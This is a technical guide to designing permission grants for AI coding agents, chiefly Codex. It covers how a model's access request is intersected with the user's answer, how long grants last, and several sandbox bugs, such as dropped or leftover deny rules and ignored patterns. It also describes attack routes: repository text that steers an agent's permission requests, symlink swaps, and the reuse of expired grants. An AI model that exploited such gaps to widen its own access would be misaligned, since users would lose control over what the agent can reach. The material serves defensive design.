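It helps to think of each side as a function that returns an access level for any path. Put the levels in order: none, then read, then write. If R(x) is the level that the request contains for path x, and A(x) is the level in the answer, the exact overlap is:

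```text
G(x) = min(R(x), A(x))    for every path x
```

If the request has write access to a file and the answer has read access, the grant has read access. If either has no access, the grant has none. The hard part is producing a short list of rules that gives these levels for every path on the disk. Codex comes close, with a few differences that a user can encounter.

### The function in Codex

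This pseudocode is a simplified version of the function, drawn from bolinfest's description and from the code that reviewers quoted while the change was still open:

```text
overlap(request, answer, cwd):

    # Network: on only if it is on in both
    network = request.network and answer.network

    # Files: check each allow rule in the answer
    files = []
    for rule in answer.files:
        if rule.access is not deny:
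            level = access_at(request.files, rule.path, cwd)
            if level covers rule.access:
                add rule to files
            # otherwise drop the whole rule

    # Exceptions: copy the deny rules from both sides
    for rule in request.files and answer.files:
        if rule.access is deny:
            add rule to files

    return files, network
```

The function also converts entries such as `:cwd` to full paths and leaves out duplicates.

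Most of the computation happens in `access_at`, which looks up a path in the request. Its name in Codex is `resolve_access_with_cwd`. It appears in *refactor*, an earlier change that put the precedence rules in one place. The most specific matching rule determines the path's access. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. If no rule matches, the request grants no access to the path.

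For example, a request might cover write access to `/srv/data` with an exception for `/srv/data/secrets`. A lookup of `/srv/data/out` returns `write`. A lookup of `/srv/data/secrets/key.pem` matches both rules and returns `none`, because the deny rule is more specific. A lookup of `/srv` also returns `none`, because both rules cover only paths below it.

The last loop is necessary because the lookup checks only the path named in the answer, not the folders beneath it. If the user allows `/srv/data`, the lookup returns write and the rule passes, even though the request excluded a folder inside it. Copying the request's deny rule restores that exclusion. Codex also copies the answer's deny rules, so a user can allow `/srv/data` and add their own exception for `/srv/data/logs`.

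The pseudocode above may grant more access than the model requested. Suppose the model requests write access to `/srv/data` but only read access to `/srv/data/config`, and the answer contains only `write /srv/data`. That rule passes the lookup, but the pseudocode doesn't copy the read-only exception because it isn't a deny rule. The agent can then write to `config`, where the exact overlap would allow only read access.

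*refactor* deals with a similar case elsewhere in Codex. Codex used to check only for deny rules before treating a policy as write access to the whole disk, but now it checks for any rule that restricts writing. bolinfest's description of the intersection mentions only deny carve-outs, so anyone who copies the design should test a read-only exception separately.

### What happens to an answer that is too broad

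When an allow rule in the answer is broader than the request, Codex appears to drop the rule instead of narrowing it to what was requested. In the code quoted in the review of bolinfest's change, the test for each allow rule returns only true or false, so it can't narrow `/srv` in the answer to the requested `/srv/data`.

Codex therefore filters the answer, which is a little different from taking a set intersection:

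| Request | Answer | Codex grants | Exact overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write `/srv` | Write `/srv/data` | Write `/srv/data` | Write `/srv/data` |
| Write `/srv/data` | Write `/srv` | Nothing | Write `/srv/data` |
| Read `/srv/data` | Write `/srv/data` | Nothing | Read `/srv/data` |
| Write `/srv/data/a` and `/srv/data/b` | Write `/srv/data` | Nothing | Write both folders |

The top two rows contain the same pair of folders, with the request and the answer swapped. Order doesn't affect a set intersection, an operation that older access-control libraries provide directly. Microsoft's *FileIOPermission.Intersect(IPermission) Method*, for instance, documents a .NET call that takes two file permissions and returns their intersection. In Codex the order matters, because only the answer's rules can pass into the grant.

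Codex tests each rule separately, so one rule that is too broad doesn't affect the others. If the answer contains `/srv` and network access, and the request included network access, the agent gets network access even if `/srv` is too broad.

Dropping and trimming both enforce the cap. Dropping is simpler to implement, and the harness never has to construct a file rule that neither side sent. But if the model asks again and the client still returns `/srv`, the second request will also fail.

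For plain paths, a designer can get the exact result with a short loop:

```text
for path in every path named in the request or the answer:
    level = lower of access_at(request, path)
                 and access_at(answer, path)
    if level is read or write:
        add an allow rule for path at that level
    else if an allow rule in the result covers path:
        add a deny rule for path
```

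The loop has to go through the paths from shortest to longest, so that a parent folder is in place before its exceptions. The loop works because access can change only at a path named in a rule. Every rule that applies to a file also applies to the deepest named folder that contains it, so the file has the same access level as that folder, both in the request and in the answer. The loop would trim `/srv` to `/srv/data` and keep the read-only exception for `config`.

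This is probably the better choice for a new design, but patterns need separate treatment because the argument about the deepest named folder doesn't hold for them.

### One request and five answers

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up a set of data files and upload a summary. The model requests:

```text
write     /srv/data
deny      /srv/data/secrets
network   on
```

The table shows what five different answers would add to the agent's access.

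| Answer | Codex adds | Exact overlap adds |
|---|---|---|
| Write `/srv/data/out` | Write `/srv/data/out` | The same |
| Write `/srv` | Nothing | Write `/srv/data`, except `secrets` |
| Read `/srv/data` | Read `/srv/data`, except `secrets` | The same |
| Network only | Network | The same |
| Write `/srv/data/secrets/key.pem` | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule for writing to `/srv/data/out` passes because the lookup returns write access for that folder. The answer leaves out network access, which Codex treats as a refusal. The agent can save its cleaned files in `out`, but it can't change the originals or upload the summary.

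The developer's answer grants write access to `/srv`. The request contains no rule for `/srv`, so the lookup returns none and Codex drops the rule from the answer. The developer thinks they have allowed the job, but the next write to `/srv/data` fails.

The **read-only rule on `/srv/data`** passes at the lower level because write access covers read access. Under the default profile it adds little, because commands can already read almost every file on the disk. It may even stop an agent from reading `/srv/data/secrets`, which the agent could read before the answer, because Codex copies the deny rule for `secrets` into the grant, and a deny rule in a grant also blocks reads that the baseline allowed.

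In the formula from the previous section, an exception only limits what the request adds, while an exception written as a rule in a Codex profile blocks the folder outright. Either meaning is defensible, but the prompt should make clear which one applies. "Block access to `/srv/data/secrets`" is clearer to the developer than a path marked as excluded.

When the developer approves only network access, the agent gets it because both the request and the answer include it. The overlap contains no file rules. The agent can now upload anything it can read, including files the developer may have had in mind when they refused write access.

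For a write to a file inside `secrets`, the lookup returns none. The file is within `/srv/data`, but the deny rule is more specific. If the developer wants the agent to replace the key, the model has to make a new request that includes it.

### Deny rules that disappeared

Codex's automatic code reviewer found the most serious defect in an early version of the change. The function kept a rule from the answer only if the rule allowed reading, so it dropped deny rules even when they were in both the request and the answer.

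The reviewer described a request for write access to the working directory except for a folder called `secret`. The client returned exactly the same rules, but Codex stored write access to the whole directory, without the exception. To trigger the error, the user only had to approve the request unchanged, which is probably the most common answer.

The prompt listed the exception and the user agreed to it, so they would have discovered the problem only if the agent changed or deleted something in `secret`. The grant was also wider than the request, which broke the rule the function was meant to enforce.

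bolinfest fixed this before merging. A later review comment describes the function as adding every deny rule from both sides, and the final description lists deny-read carve-outs among the things it preserves.

### Deny rules left behind after a refusal

The fix overcorrected slightly. A reviewer, viyatb-oai, working with problems Codex had found, pointed out that the function now kept deny rules even when no file access remained for them to limit.

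In the example above, this affects the developer who allowed only the network. Codex drops the write access to `/srv/data` but still stores the deny rule for `/srv/data/secrets`. From then on, commands can use the network but can no longer read `/srv/data/secrets`.

The developer would see a command fail for no obvious reason. A test suite that loads a certificate from that folder might pass in the morning and fail after the developer approved a download. Since the developer had only granted access, they would be unlikely to suspect the permission system. If the grant was for the session, the failures would continue in later turns. No secret leaks this way, but a developer who can't explain the error may turn the sandbox off.

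The first answer in the table probably has the same problem. Write access to `/srv/data/out` is unrelated to `secrets`, but a function that copies every deny rule would still block `secrets`. viyatb-oai proposed keeping a deny rule only when it limits a file grant that Codex has accepted. The last two lines of the loop above do this.

It is unclear whether the merged version includes that fix. viyatb-oai approved the change, called the remaining problems non-blocking, and noted that later changes in the series didn't cover them. bolinfest updated the code again before merging it on 21 April. The final description reflects viyatb-oai's separate comment about sending the working directory to clients, but it doesn't mention leftover deny rules.

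The next day's follow-up doesn't settle the matter either. According to its text in the history of bolinfest's *clients* (2026), it changes the intersection to tie relative deny patterns to the request's directory and to remove duplicate allow rules before copying the deny rules. A reviewer should assume the defect is still there until a test on the installed version shows otherwise.

### Patterns ignored for a specific file

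viyatb-oai's other example is a request to write to the working directory, `/repo`, with a deny rule for `**/*.env`. The client returns write access to one file, `/repo/.env`. The answer should fail, because the request excluded every file whose name ends in `.env`.

The lookup checked ordinary paths and entries such as `:cwd` but skipped patterns. Because `/repo` was writable, it treated `/repo/.env` as writable too and accepted the rule. The function then copied the deny pattern into the grant, so the grant both allowed and denied the same file.

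The result depends on which part of Codex handles the write. In some parts, the deny pattern takes precedence, and the agent can't change a file that the user has just approved by name. Other parts call `can_write_path_with_cwd()`, which treats the file as writable, so the agent gets access that the model had specifically excluded from its request.

A client that offers only the items in the request would never send this answer. It could come from a client with a file picker, or from a reviewing program that names the file the agent appears to need. To fix this, viyatb-oai suggested comparing each specific path with the request's deny patterns before accepting it. As with the leftover deny rules, there is no confirmed fix in the merge or the follow-up.

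OpenCode, another coding agent, had a related fault. fengjikui (2026) explains in *fix(glob)* that OpenCode's file-search tool checked permission for the pattern the model searched for, but not for the files the tool found. Once a user had allowed a broad pattern, deny rules for particular paths were never applied. The fix fengjikui proposed in July 2026 also checks the matched files. Both products compared a pattern with a rule at one level and missed the conflict at another.

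### Why patterns are easier to deny than to allow

The overlap between two patterns can't always be written as a single pattern. Suppose the request allows files that match `data*` and the answer allows files that match `*data`. The files `data-old-data` and `data` match both patterns, but the combined pattern `data*data` misses `data`. A harness that allows patterns in both the request and the answer has to produce several rules for one overlap, or keep both patterns and check every file against each.

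Deny patterns avoid this problem because a file is outside the overlap if either side denies it, so the harness only has to keep both lists. Codex avoids much of the problem because its profiles support patterns mainly for denying reads. For `read` and `write` rules, OpenAI recommends exact paths or whole folders where possible, since allow patterns work less consistently across operating systems.

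On Linux, WSL (Linux running inside Windows) and native Windows, deny patterns can miss deeply nested files. Codex may have to search for matching files before it starts the sandbox and block the ones it finds, and the `glob_scan_max_depth` setting controls how many levels down it looks. If the depth is 3, a rule for `**/*.env` covers a file at the top of the project but not one at `services/billing/config/prod/.env`. Greater depths cover more files but make each start slower.

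The depth is therefore part of the permission, even though it looks like a performance setting. Two profiles with identical rules but different depths can leave different files readable. In April, bolinfest found that Codex dropped the depth when it converted its internal sandbox policy into a permission profile. If a client then sent that profile back, the rules looked the same but could block fewer files. The fix preserves the depth through conversion, merging and intersection. It also makes Codex use the newer message format whenever a depth is present, because the older format's `read` and `write` lists have no field for it.

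If the request and the answer have different depths, the larger one is the safe choice because a deeper search can only block more. A model or user who knows the project's layout can avoid this choice by writing `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env` as separate rules.

### Exceptions under a different rule order

Copying deny rules into the grant works in Codex because the most specific rule wins, wherever it is in the list. Other systems decide conflicts by the rules' position, so copying the deny rules can fail there.

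Deep Agents, LangChain's library for building agents, checks file rules in order and applies the first one that matches, according to LangChain's *FilesystemPermission*. A harness therefore has to put the copied deny rules at the top of the list, because if they came last, the rule allowing `/srv/data` would match first and open `secrets`.

The library also allows access when no rule matches, so an empty list under LangChain's rules would open every path, whereas an empty overlap in Codex adds no permissions. A harness built on LangChain's format has to end each list with a rule that denies everything else.

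Agent Safehouse, a tool that writes sandbox policies for coding agents, uses the opposite order, in which a later rule overrides an earlier one. Its *policy architecture* describes a block of deny rules that the tool always places last, so that no earlier grant can override it. The block currently protects the tool's own settings file from changes inside the sandbox, and a user can turn off this protection with a command-line option.

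A final block reliably preserves exceptions that must hold whatever the user answers. It also leaves less room for error, because the harness doesn't need to work out which rule is more specific. The drawback is that nobody can reopen a folder inside a denied one, as the `~/Documents/codex` profile does. This is probably worth accepting for mid-task grants, because a user can always answer a new request for the smaller folder.

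### Network access and host names

The network part of a Codex request is a single on/off value with no exceptions, so the overlap is on if both the request and the answer are on, and off otherwise.

A system that lets requests list individual hosts, as the section on writing requests recommends, needs more than this. Codex's permission profiles, for example, already accept several kinds of host rule. `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself, `**.example.com` matches both, and `*` alone matches every host.

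| Request | Answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| `*.example.com` | `api.example.com` | `api.example.com` |
| `*.example.com` | `example.com` | None |
| `**.example.com` | `example.com` | `example.com` |
| `**.example.com` | `*.example.com` | `*.example.com` |
| `*.example.com` | `**.api.example.com` | `**.api.example.com` |
| `*` | `*.github.com` | `*.github.com` |

The harness has to compare the parts of the name between the dots, because comparing the text would get most of these wrong. Checking only the end of the name also fails, since `notexample.com` ends in `example.com` and may belong to someone else. Before comparing names, the harness should put them in a standard form. Codex changes them to lower case and removes spaces at the ends, a final dot and simple port numbers. Removing the port turns a rule for `example.com:8443` into a rule for the whole host.

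The table assumes that `*.example.com` covers subdomains at any depth. In web security certificates, the same notation covers only one level. With that meaning, the overlap in the fifth row would be `api.example.com` alone, which is neither of the two patterns. A designer should decide which meaning applies before writing the comparison.

Exceptions are simpler to handle for hosts than for files because, in Codex's profiles, a rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it, however specific the allow rule is. The harness can compare every allowed host in the request with every allowed host in the answer, keep the overlaps, and then add the deny rules from both. If the request excludes `ads.example.com` and the answer allows it, the host stays blocked without a separate check.

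Two cases still need care, and one is an empty result. If the request allows only `github.com` and the answer allows only `gitlab.com`, no host is left. OpenAI's reference table for profiles says that Codex blocks domain requests when there are no `allow` entries, but the guide further down says that enabling the network gives full access by default. If a harness produced an empty list and left the network on, Codex could block every domain or allow them all, depending on which description the code follows. Turning the network off whenever the list is empty avoids this uncertainty.

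The other case is local addresses on the developer's own machine, such as `localhost`. Codex blocks these by default unless a profile allows them by name, partly because a website can try to trick a program into contacting private services. So `*` doesn't open `localhost`, even though the pattern matches it. If the request contains `*` and the answer contains `localhost`, a simple comparison would return `localhost` as an explicit rule, which would open a local database the original request couldn't reach. The harness should leave local addresses out of the overlap unless the request names them too.

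### Adding other types of permission

Each new type of permission needs its own overlap rule. In early 2026, Codex profiles could also contain macOS-specific permissions. The documentation accompanying Chen's *chore* (2026) lists access to system preferences, the calendar, accessibility features and automation, which lets one app control another.

Most of these would have been easy to combine. Preferences could be read-only or read-write, so the overlap was the lower level. Automation was either `true`, for every app, or a list of apps such as Notes, so the overlap of `true` and a list was the list. But commands could read system preferences if the profile had no macOS section, and couldn't if it had one that didn't mention preferences. A function that returned an empty section after a refusal would therefore have taken away access that the agent already had, much as the leftover deny rules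 did.

OpenAI removed the macOS permissions from the profile on 27 March 2026 because it no longer wanted to grant them during a task and because they required extra code in the approval prompts, the protocol and the terminal client. After that, the intersection only had to cover file and network permissions.

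## Choosing whether a grant lasts for one command, one turn or the session

After Codex finds the permissions that the request and the answer have in common, it must determine how long the agent can use them. Hurd's first version covered a single command and deferred the question of keeping permissions longer. Mousseau's `request_permissions` tool extended access to a running turn. A day later, on 9 March 2026, Hurd merged pull request 14009, *feat(core) Persist request_permission data across turns* (2026), which lets a grant last for the session.

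### What starts and ends each lifetime

| | One command | One turn | The session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | When the user approves the command | When Codex records the grant | When Codex records the grant |
| What can use it | That command and any process it starts | Later commands in the same turn | Later commands in the same turn and in later turns |
| Ends | When the command finishes | When the turn finishes, fails or stops early | When the session ends |

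A grant made through `request_permissions` lasts for one turn by default, but the turn doesn't always end when the user expects. According to *codex-app-server*, a client can add a message to a running turn without starting a new one. Suppose a developer approves network access for an install and, while the agent is still working, types "also tidy up the config files". The agent then tidies the files with network access still granted. If the developer had waited for the agent to finish, the same message would have started a new turn without network access.

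Closing a window doesn't necessarily end a session either. After the last client disconnects, the app-server keeps the conversation in memory until it has gone 30 minutes with no client and no activity. A session grant probably lasts at least that long if the app-server keeps running.

### Three turns under each lifetime

Suppose a developer is working under the `:workspace` profile, with npm's cache inside the project folder. Some of the work needs network access, and some needs write access to `~/reports`, which is outside the workspace.

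1. The developer asks for a fix to the date handling. The agent runs two installs, one for a date library and one for its type definitions. Both need the network.
2. The developer asks for a short report on the change. One command writes it to `~/reports`, and another corrects a heading.
3. The developer asks for the newest version of the library. One command downloads it, and another updates the report.

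The model asks for each permission separately when it first needs it, and the developer approves every request. The table gives the number of prompts and lists the extra access still available after each turn ends.

| Lifetime | Prompts in turns 1, 2 and 3 | Total prompts | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | None | None | None |
| Turn | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | None | None | None |
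| Session | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Network | Network and `~/reports` | Network and `~/reports` |

Neither command grants nor turn grants leave the agent with any access once the turn ends. With command grants, the agent loses network access as soon as each install finishes. With turn grants, it keeps that access until the end of the turn, so in turn 3 it has access to the network and the reports folder at the same time.

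Session grants require the fewest prompts, but they leave the network open during turn 2, when nothing needs it. If the agent runs the project's tests in that turn, malicious code in the new library could upload any key it can read. The folder grant is much less worrying if `~/reports` holds only reports, because the worst a command can do there is damage them.

Six prompts over three turns are tolerable. But in a job with thirty installs, a user would probably consider one prompt for permission lasting the whole turn more carefully than thirty separate prompts.

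In this example, the best choice is probably a turn grant for the network and a session grant for the folder. The developer sees three prompts, one in each turn, and only `~/reports` stays accessible between turns. In general, access that lets data leave the machine should end early, while access to a folder that holds only the task's output can last longer.

Codex makes this harder if the model asks for both permissions at once. The answer has a single `scope` field, which applies to everything in it, so the user can't keep the folder for the session and the network for the turn. They could grant only the folder and wait for the model to ask for the network again, but that costs another prompt. Since it is usually better to show related permissions together, a new design should let the answer set a lifetime for each item:

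```text
Write to /Users/me/reports      [ this turn | this session ]
Connect to any internet host    [ this turn | this session ]
```

The shorter lifetime should be the default for both, as it is in Codex.

Single-command grants suit a one-off, unusual step, such as a download from an unfamiliar site. They become tiresome when the agent has to repeat a step, such as retrying a failed install with a different version.

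### Ending a grant before the turn does

A turn can contain several pieces of work, and a permission may be needed for only one of them. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested PORTICO, a system that ends a grant when the piece of work that justified it is over.

In one task, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. At first it can use only the API file and its tests. When it requests the serialization file, PORTICO checks the request against rules written for that task and grants access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the access and rejects further attempts to use it. The agent can't regain access just by asking again. A new event outside its control has to justify the access, such as approval from a person or the start of another phase of the task.

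Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks. When the agent tried to reuse a grant after the work had ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them all. In a separate scripted test, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes, and the other version allowed them all.

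As expected, withdrawing grants blocked their reuse. More usefully, withdrawing them early did not make the agent less successful, although there were few tests and somebody had to write the rules for each task beforehand. Codex has no such rules and can't reliably detect when a piece of work is over. A harness could still end grants based on events it can detect itself. For instance, a prompt could offer network access "until `npm install` succeeds", which would allow a few failed attempts without leaving the network open for the rest of the turn.

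### Zed's choices, including "always"

In Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user can allow access for one tool action, for the rest of the thread, or always (*Sandboxing*). The first two correspond to Codex's command and session grants, but Zed has no equivalent of a turn grant. A user who expects four installs in the next few minutes has to approve each one or leave the access open for the rest of the thread.

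When the user chooses "always", Zed saves the permission in `settings.json`. For the npm case, the saved entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "agent": {
    "sandbox_permissions": {
      "network_hosts": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
      "write_paths": ["/Users/me/.npm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent can then use that host and folder without a prompt, including in new conversations, so the user has in effect changed the baseline. Zed recommends one-time approval for unfamiliar commands, and longer grants only for access the user expects to need again.

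Codex's permission requests have no "always" option. A user who wants permanent access has to edit a profile, which takes longer but is probably safer, because a prompt comes while the user is trying to finish something, which is a poor time to make a decision that may apply for years. Zed's "always" option is easier to defend than one in Codex would be. Zed can limit network access to named hosts on macOS and Linux, so a permanent grant can be quite narrow, while a permanent network grant in Codex would cover the whole internet.

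Approvals in GitLab's Duo agent reset at the end of each session, so users have to repeat them. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* describes a plan to save approvals in files under `~/.gitlab/duo`, with separate categories for actions to allow, ask about and deny. GitLab has paused that work.

Users need to know what a grant covers as well as how long it lasts, because two buttons that both read "Allow for this session" can carry very different risks. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists choices much like Zed's: allow once, allow for the session, or always allow on this machine. The longer approvals apply to a tool, so if a user allows the terminal tool for the session after seeing one harmless command, Snowflake's agent generally won't prompt for later terminal commands in that chat. A session grant in Codex opens a named folder or the network and leaves the rest of the sandbox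 in place.

### Fixing a grant to the directory the user approved

A grant that lasts beyond the current turn may still be in force when the working directory changes, because a Codex client can set a different directory at the start of any turn. Rules that depend on the directory would then apply to different files.

Suppose a read-only session is working in `/Users/me/shop`, and the model requests permission to write there, except to files that hold passwords:

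```text
write   :cwd
deny    **/*.env
```

The developer approves both rules for the session. The next turn runs in `/Users/me/infra`, and the result depends on how Codex stored the grant.

| Stored form | What the grant allows in the next turn |
|---|---|
| Both rules as the model wrote them | Writes to `infra`, except to its `.env` files |
| A full path for the folder, but a relative pattern | Writes to all of `shop`, including its `.env` files |
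| Full paths for both | Writes to `shop`, except to its `.env` files |

Only the last row matches what the developer approved. In the first row, the agent gains access to a folder that nobody reviewed. The problem in the middle row is less obvious because the agent is still limited to the right folder, but the exception now applies to `infra` instead of `shop`. It no longer protects the passwords in `shop`, and it stops commands from reading `.env` files in `infra` that the baseline lets them read.

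In pull request 18275, bolinfest made Codex store `:cwd` and `:project_roots` as full paths but left patterns such as `**/*.env` relative, which produced the middle row. Pull request 18867, a follow-up on 22 April 2026, converts the patterns too. According to its description in the history of *app-server* (bolinfest, 2026), the reason is that the meaning of a stored grant should depend on the directory the user reviewed, not the one where the agent later uses the grant.

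After both changes, Codex stores the grant in this form:

```text
write   /Users/me/shop
deny    /Users/me/shop/**/*.env
```

Codex has to convert `:cwd` before it stores the grant. If it converted `:cwd` each time a command ran, it would use whatever the working directory was at that moment. Turn grants also need to be converted before they are stored when several agents share a job, since the agents' working directories can differ even within one turn.

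Zed points out that the user approves a path, while the operating system gives access to a particular file or folder, and even a full path can later lead to a different one. A program could replace an approved folder with a symbolic link to the folder that holds the user's login keys. If the harness looks up the path again before the next command, it may open the keys under the old approval.

On Linux, Zed prevents this by opening the approved path and keeping hold of the folder it finds, so the grant doesn't pass to a folder that later replaces it. Zed can't guarantee this for files on a Windows drive that the agent reaches through WSL, although the company failed to exploit the gap in its own tests. The risk grows with the lifetime of the grant, because a command grant leaves little time for a swap while a session grant may leave hours. Converting `:cwd` to a full path doesn't address this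 problem, so anyone reviewing Codex should check for it separately.

### Matching a repeated request to a stored grant

A command can use a live grant without any matching, because Codex adds the stored permissions to the command's sandbox. Matching is needed when the model requests access it already has, so that the user doesn't have to answer the same question twice. The model may repeat a request because it has failed to track an earlier approval, or because it attaches the permission to a command as a precaution.

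Comparing the text of the request with the stored grant would fail here. The model asks for `:cwd`, but the grant contains `/Users/me/shop`. In pull request 18867, bolinfest made Codex compare both in the same form. For the grant above, it works roughly like this:

1. The model again requests write access to `:cwd`, except for `**/*.env`.
2. Codex combines this request with the stored grant. The result contains the folder twice, once as `:cwd` and once as a full path.
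3. Codex converts the relative entries to full paths, using the directory of the new request, and removes the duplicate.
4. It compares the result with the stored grant. They match, so the model gets its answer without a prompt.

If the duplicate stayed, it could make an identical request look different from the grant, and Codex might then prompt the user again or reject the request.

If the model sends the same text from `/Users/me/infra`, the entries become paths in `infra`. They don't match the stored grant, so Codex can't reuse it. bolinfest added tests to check that a repeated request passes from the original directory but not from a later one.

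Codex's tests cover a request that repeats the grant, but a designer also has to handle requests that are smaller than the grant or only partly inside it. A sensible design skips the prompt only when the grant already gives at least the requested access to every path, and to the network if the request includes it. A request for `/Users/me/shop/src` would pass without a prompt, but a request for `/Users/me/shop/.env` would need one because the grant excludes that file.

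If only part of the request is new, the client should ask about that part and mention the access already granted. Suppose the agent already has network access for the session and now requests the network and `~/tax`. A prompt that listed only the folder would hide the main risk, that the agent could upload the tax files. The client could add "The agent already has network access for this session."

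### Resuming or forking a session

OpenAI documents how Codex resumes and forks conversations, but not what happens to session grants in every case.

The clearest case is a session that is still running in memory. When a client asks to resume it, Codex reconnects the client to that same session, according to OpenAI's *codex-rs*. The session hasn't ended, so a session grant should still apply. If the client sends different settings, Codex warns about the mismatch but still reconnects, so a client that sends a narrower profile can't assume that profile is now in effect.

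If Codex has stopped and must load the conversation from disk, it is less certain whether the grants still apply. The saved history may record that the user approved a folder, but that record does not itself grant access. A design should probably drop the grants and let the model ask again. The user may be returning after a week, and one more prompt is a small interruption that reminds them what the agent can reach.

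When a user resumes a session by its name or ID, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually restores the permission mode the session ended in. It never restores `bypassPermissions`, its broadest mode, which skips permission prompts, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The user has to turn that mode on again at launch. The rule covers general modes, but the same reasoning applies to grants for particular folders: a permission that allows more should depend less on a decision from an earlier day.

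In Claude Code, the permission mode of a resumed session also depends on how the user resumes it. A session picked from a list generally starts in the mode a new one would, whereas resuming the same session by name restores its old mode. A product with rules like these needs to show the current permissions after every resume, because few users will remember the difference.

Forking copies a conversation's history into a new conversation, so the user can try another approach without losing the first. The copied history may lead the model to act as if it still has access to a folder, whether or not Codex has copied the grant. The safer design gives the fork only the baseline permissions, because the user approved access for one line of work and may have forked to try something riskier.

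Codex can roll back a conversation by removing recent turns from the model's context, and one of those turns may contain an approval. If the session grant survives the rollback, the agent still has the access but no longer has the approval in its context. Removing a turn should therefore also remove any grant made during it.

Resuming or forking a session can also affect the limits around a grant. A client can send a complete permission profile when it does either. viyatb-oai reviewed bolinfest's draft of the change that introduced this and found that it reset the settings of the network proxy, which restricts traffic to permitted hosts. A session could resume with the same visible profile but without its list of allowed hosts, and a network grant would then cover far more hosts than before. bolinfest revised the change after the review, but it is unclear whether the revision fixed this.

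### Passing grants to a subagent

Codex can start subagents, separate agents that take on part of a job. They inherit the current sandbox policy. OpenAI's *Subagents* adds that Codex also passes on choices the user made during the session, such as changes through `/permissions`. *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* (2026) made subagents share the parent agent's command rules as well.

This suggests that a subagent might also receive grants made through `request_permissions`, but none of these sources establishes it. Either design is defensible. Passing the grants down lets five subagents install packages after one approval, while withholding them may lead each subagent to prompt the user for access the main agent already has.

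When subagents inherit permissions automatically, an approval is broader than it looks. A developer who allows network access for one agent may not expect five others to use it, particularly if Codex starts them after the developer has answered the prompt. Inheritance also makes it harder to decide when the grant should end, because each subagent works in its own conversation with its own turns and may still be running when the parent's turn ends.

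A careful design would let the parent pass on only the permissions the subagent's job needs, and would end them no later than the parent's own grant. The prompt should mention subagents if the grant can reach them. When a subagent makes its own request, the user needs to know where it came from. In the terminal version of Codex, such a prompt can appear while the user is viewing the main conversation. It shows the name of the subagent's conversation, which the user can open by pressing `o` before answering.

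### Withdrawing a grant early

Users can't withdraw a grant they have forgotten about. Zed has a padlock icon in each conversation, and pointing at it shows the current state of the sandbox. Other clients could list each active grant with its lifetime and a button to remove it.

In Codex, a user can end a turn grant by interrupting the turn. It is less clear how to withdraw a session grant. Starting a new session avoids the old grant, but the user loses the conversation. A client can send a narrower profile with the next message, but OpenAI doesn't make clear whether this removes a stored grant or only changes the baseline permissions it adds to.

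Even changing the baseline can go wrong. viyatb-oai found that, in the draft, Codex queued the new profile and the user's message without first checking the profile. If Codex then rejected the profile as invalid, the message would still start a turn under the old, broader permissions, while the user believed they had tightened the sandbox. The published discussion doesn't confirm a fix here either. A harness should apply the narrower permissions first and refuse to start the turn if that fails.

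A narrower profile can reasonably leave existing deny rules in place. bolinfest's change keeps them when a client overrides the profile for a turn, so a client that omits `**/*.env` from the new profile doesn't accidentally make those files readable.

Removing a grant from the list may not stop a program that is already using it. Suppose the agent starts a development server during a turn with network access and leaves it running. The operating system normally sets a program's sandbox when the program starts, so the server may keep its network access after the turn ends. Santos-Grueiro describes a similar limit in PORTICO: if several actions can run at once, withdrawing a grant stops new actions but not those the system has already permitted, unless the system checks again immediately before each one takes effect.

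A client can stop all of a conversation's background terminals with Codex's experimental `thread/backgroundTerminals/clean` request. Sending it after every turn would shut down servers that the developer wants to keep. A better design would record which grant each process started with. When that grant ends, the client could stop the process, restart it with the baseline permissions, or tell the developer that the process still has the old access.

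## Setting the answer when no person is there to give it

An agent that works overnight or on a build server can request more access when nobody is there to reply, so the designer has to decide beforehand what happens. The safest default is to refuse the request and let the agent continue with the permissions it already has.

### Four settings that stop the prompts

Codex users can avoid permission prompts in four ways. Suppose a session starts under `:workspace`, and the model requests network access and write access to `~/.npm`:

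| Setting | What happens to the request | What commands can reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_policy = "never"` | Nobody sees it, and Codex grants nothing | The baseline |
| A granular policy with `request_permissions = false` | Codex denies it, but can still show other kinds of prompt | The baseline, plus anything those other prompts allow |
| `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"` | A second agent answers it | The baseline, plus anything the reviewer allows |
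| `--sandbox danger-full-access` | The model has no need to make it | Everything the user's account can reach |

People easily confuse the first and last rows, partly because one flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, turns off both the prompts and the sandbox. OpenAI's sample configuration also labels `never` "risky", which is fair for a session without a sandbox. In a sandboxed session, `never` is stricter than the default policy, because the default lets a user approve more access.

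The desktop app may add to the confusion. OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, describes three modes: ask the user, send requests to the automatic reviewer, or allow full access. None refuses every request, so a user who wants no prompts and no extra access has to set `never` in the configuration.

Combining `never` with the automatic reviewer doesn't work either. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise pause for a person. Under `never`, no requests pause, so none reach the reviewer. A developer who wants requests to go to the reviewer instead of a person needs `on-request`, or a granular policy that leaves the relevant prompts on.

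An administrator can rule out the option in the last row. OpenAI's *running codex safely* gives the company's rule for its own staff, which allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes.

### Why no answer should add no access

A developer who turns off prompts has asked Codex not to interrupt them. They don't know which folders or hosts the model will request later, so they can't have agreed to those requests.

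In the capping formula, a missing answer counts as an empty one, so the agent keeps only its baseline. If the harness treated a missing answer as approval, the cap would remove nothing, and the model would choose its own permissions, up to the administrator's ceiling. An attacker who could influence the model's requests through text planted in the repository would be able to do the same.

If the harness wrongly refuses a request, the job usually fails, and the developer can run it again with a wider profile. But if it wrongly allows one, a command might upload a key, which nobody can undo.

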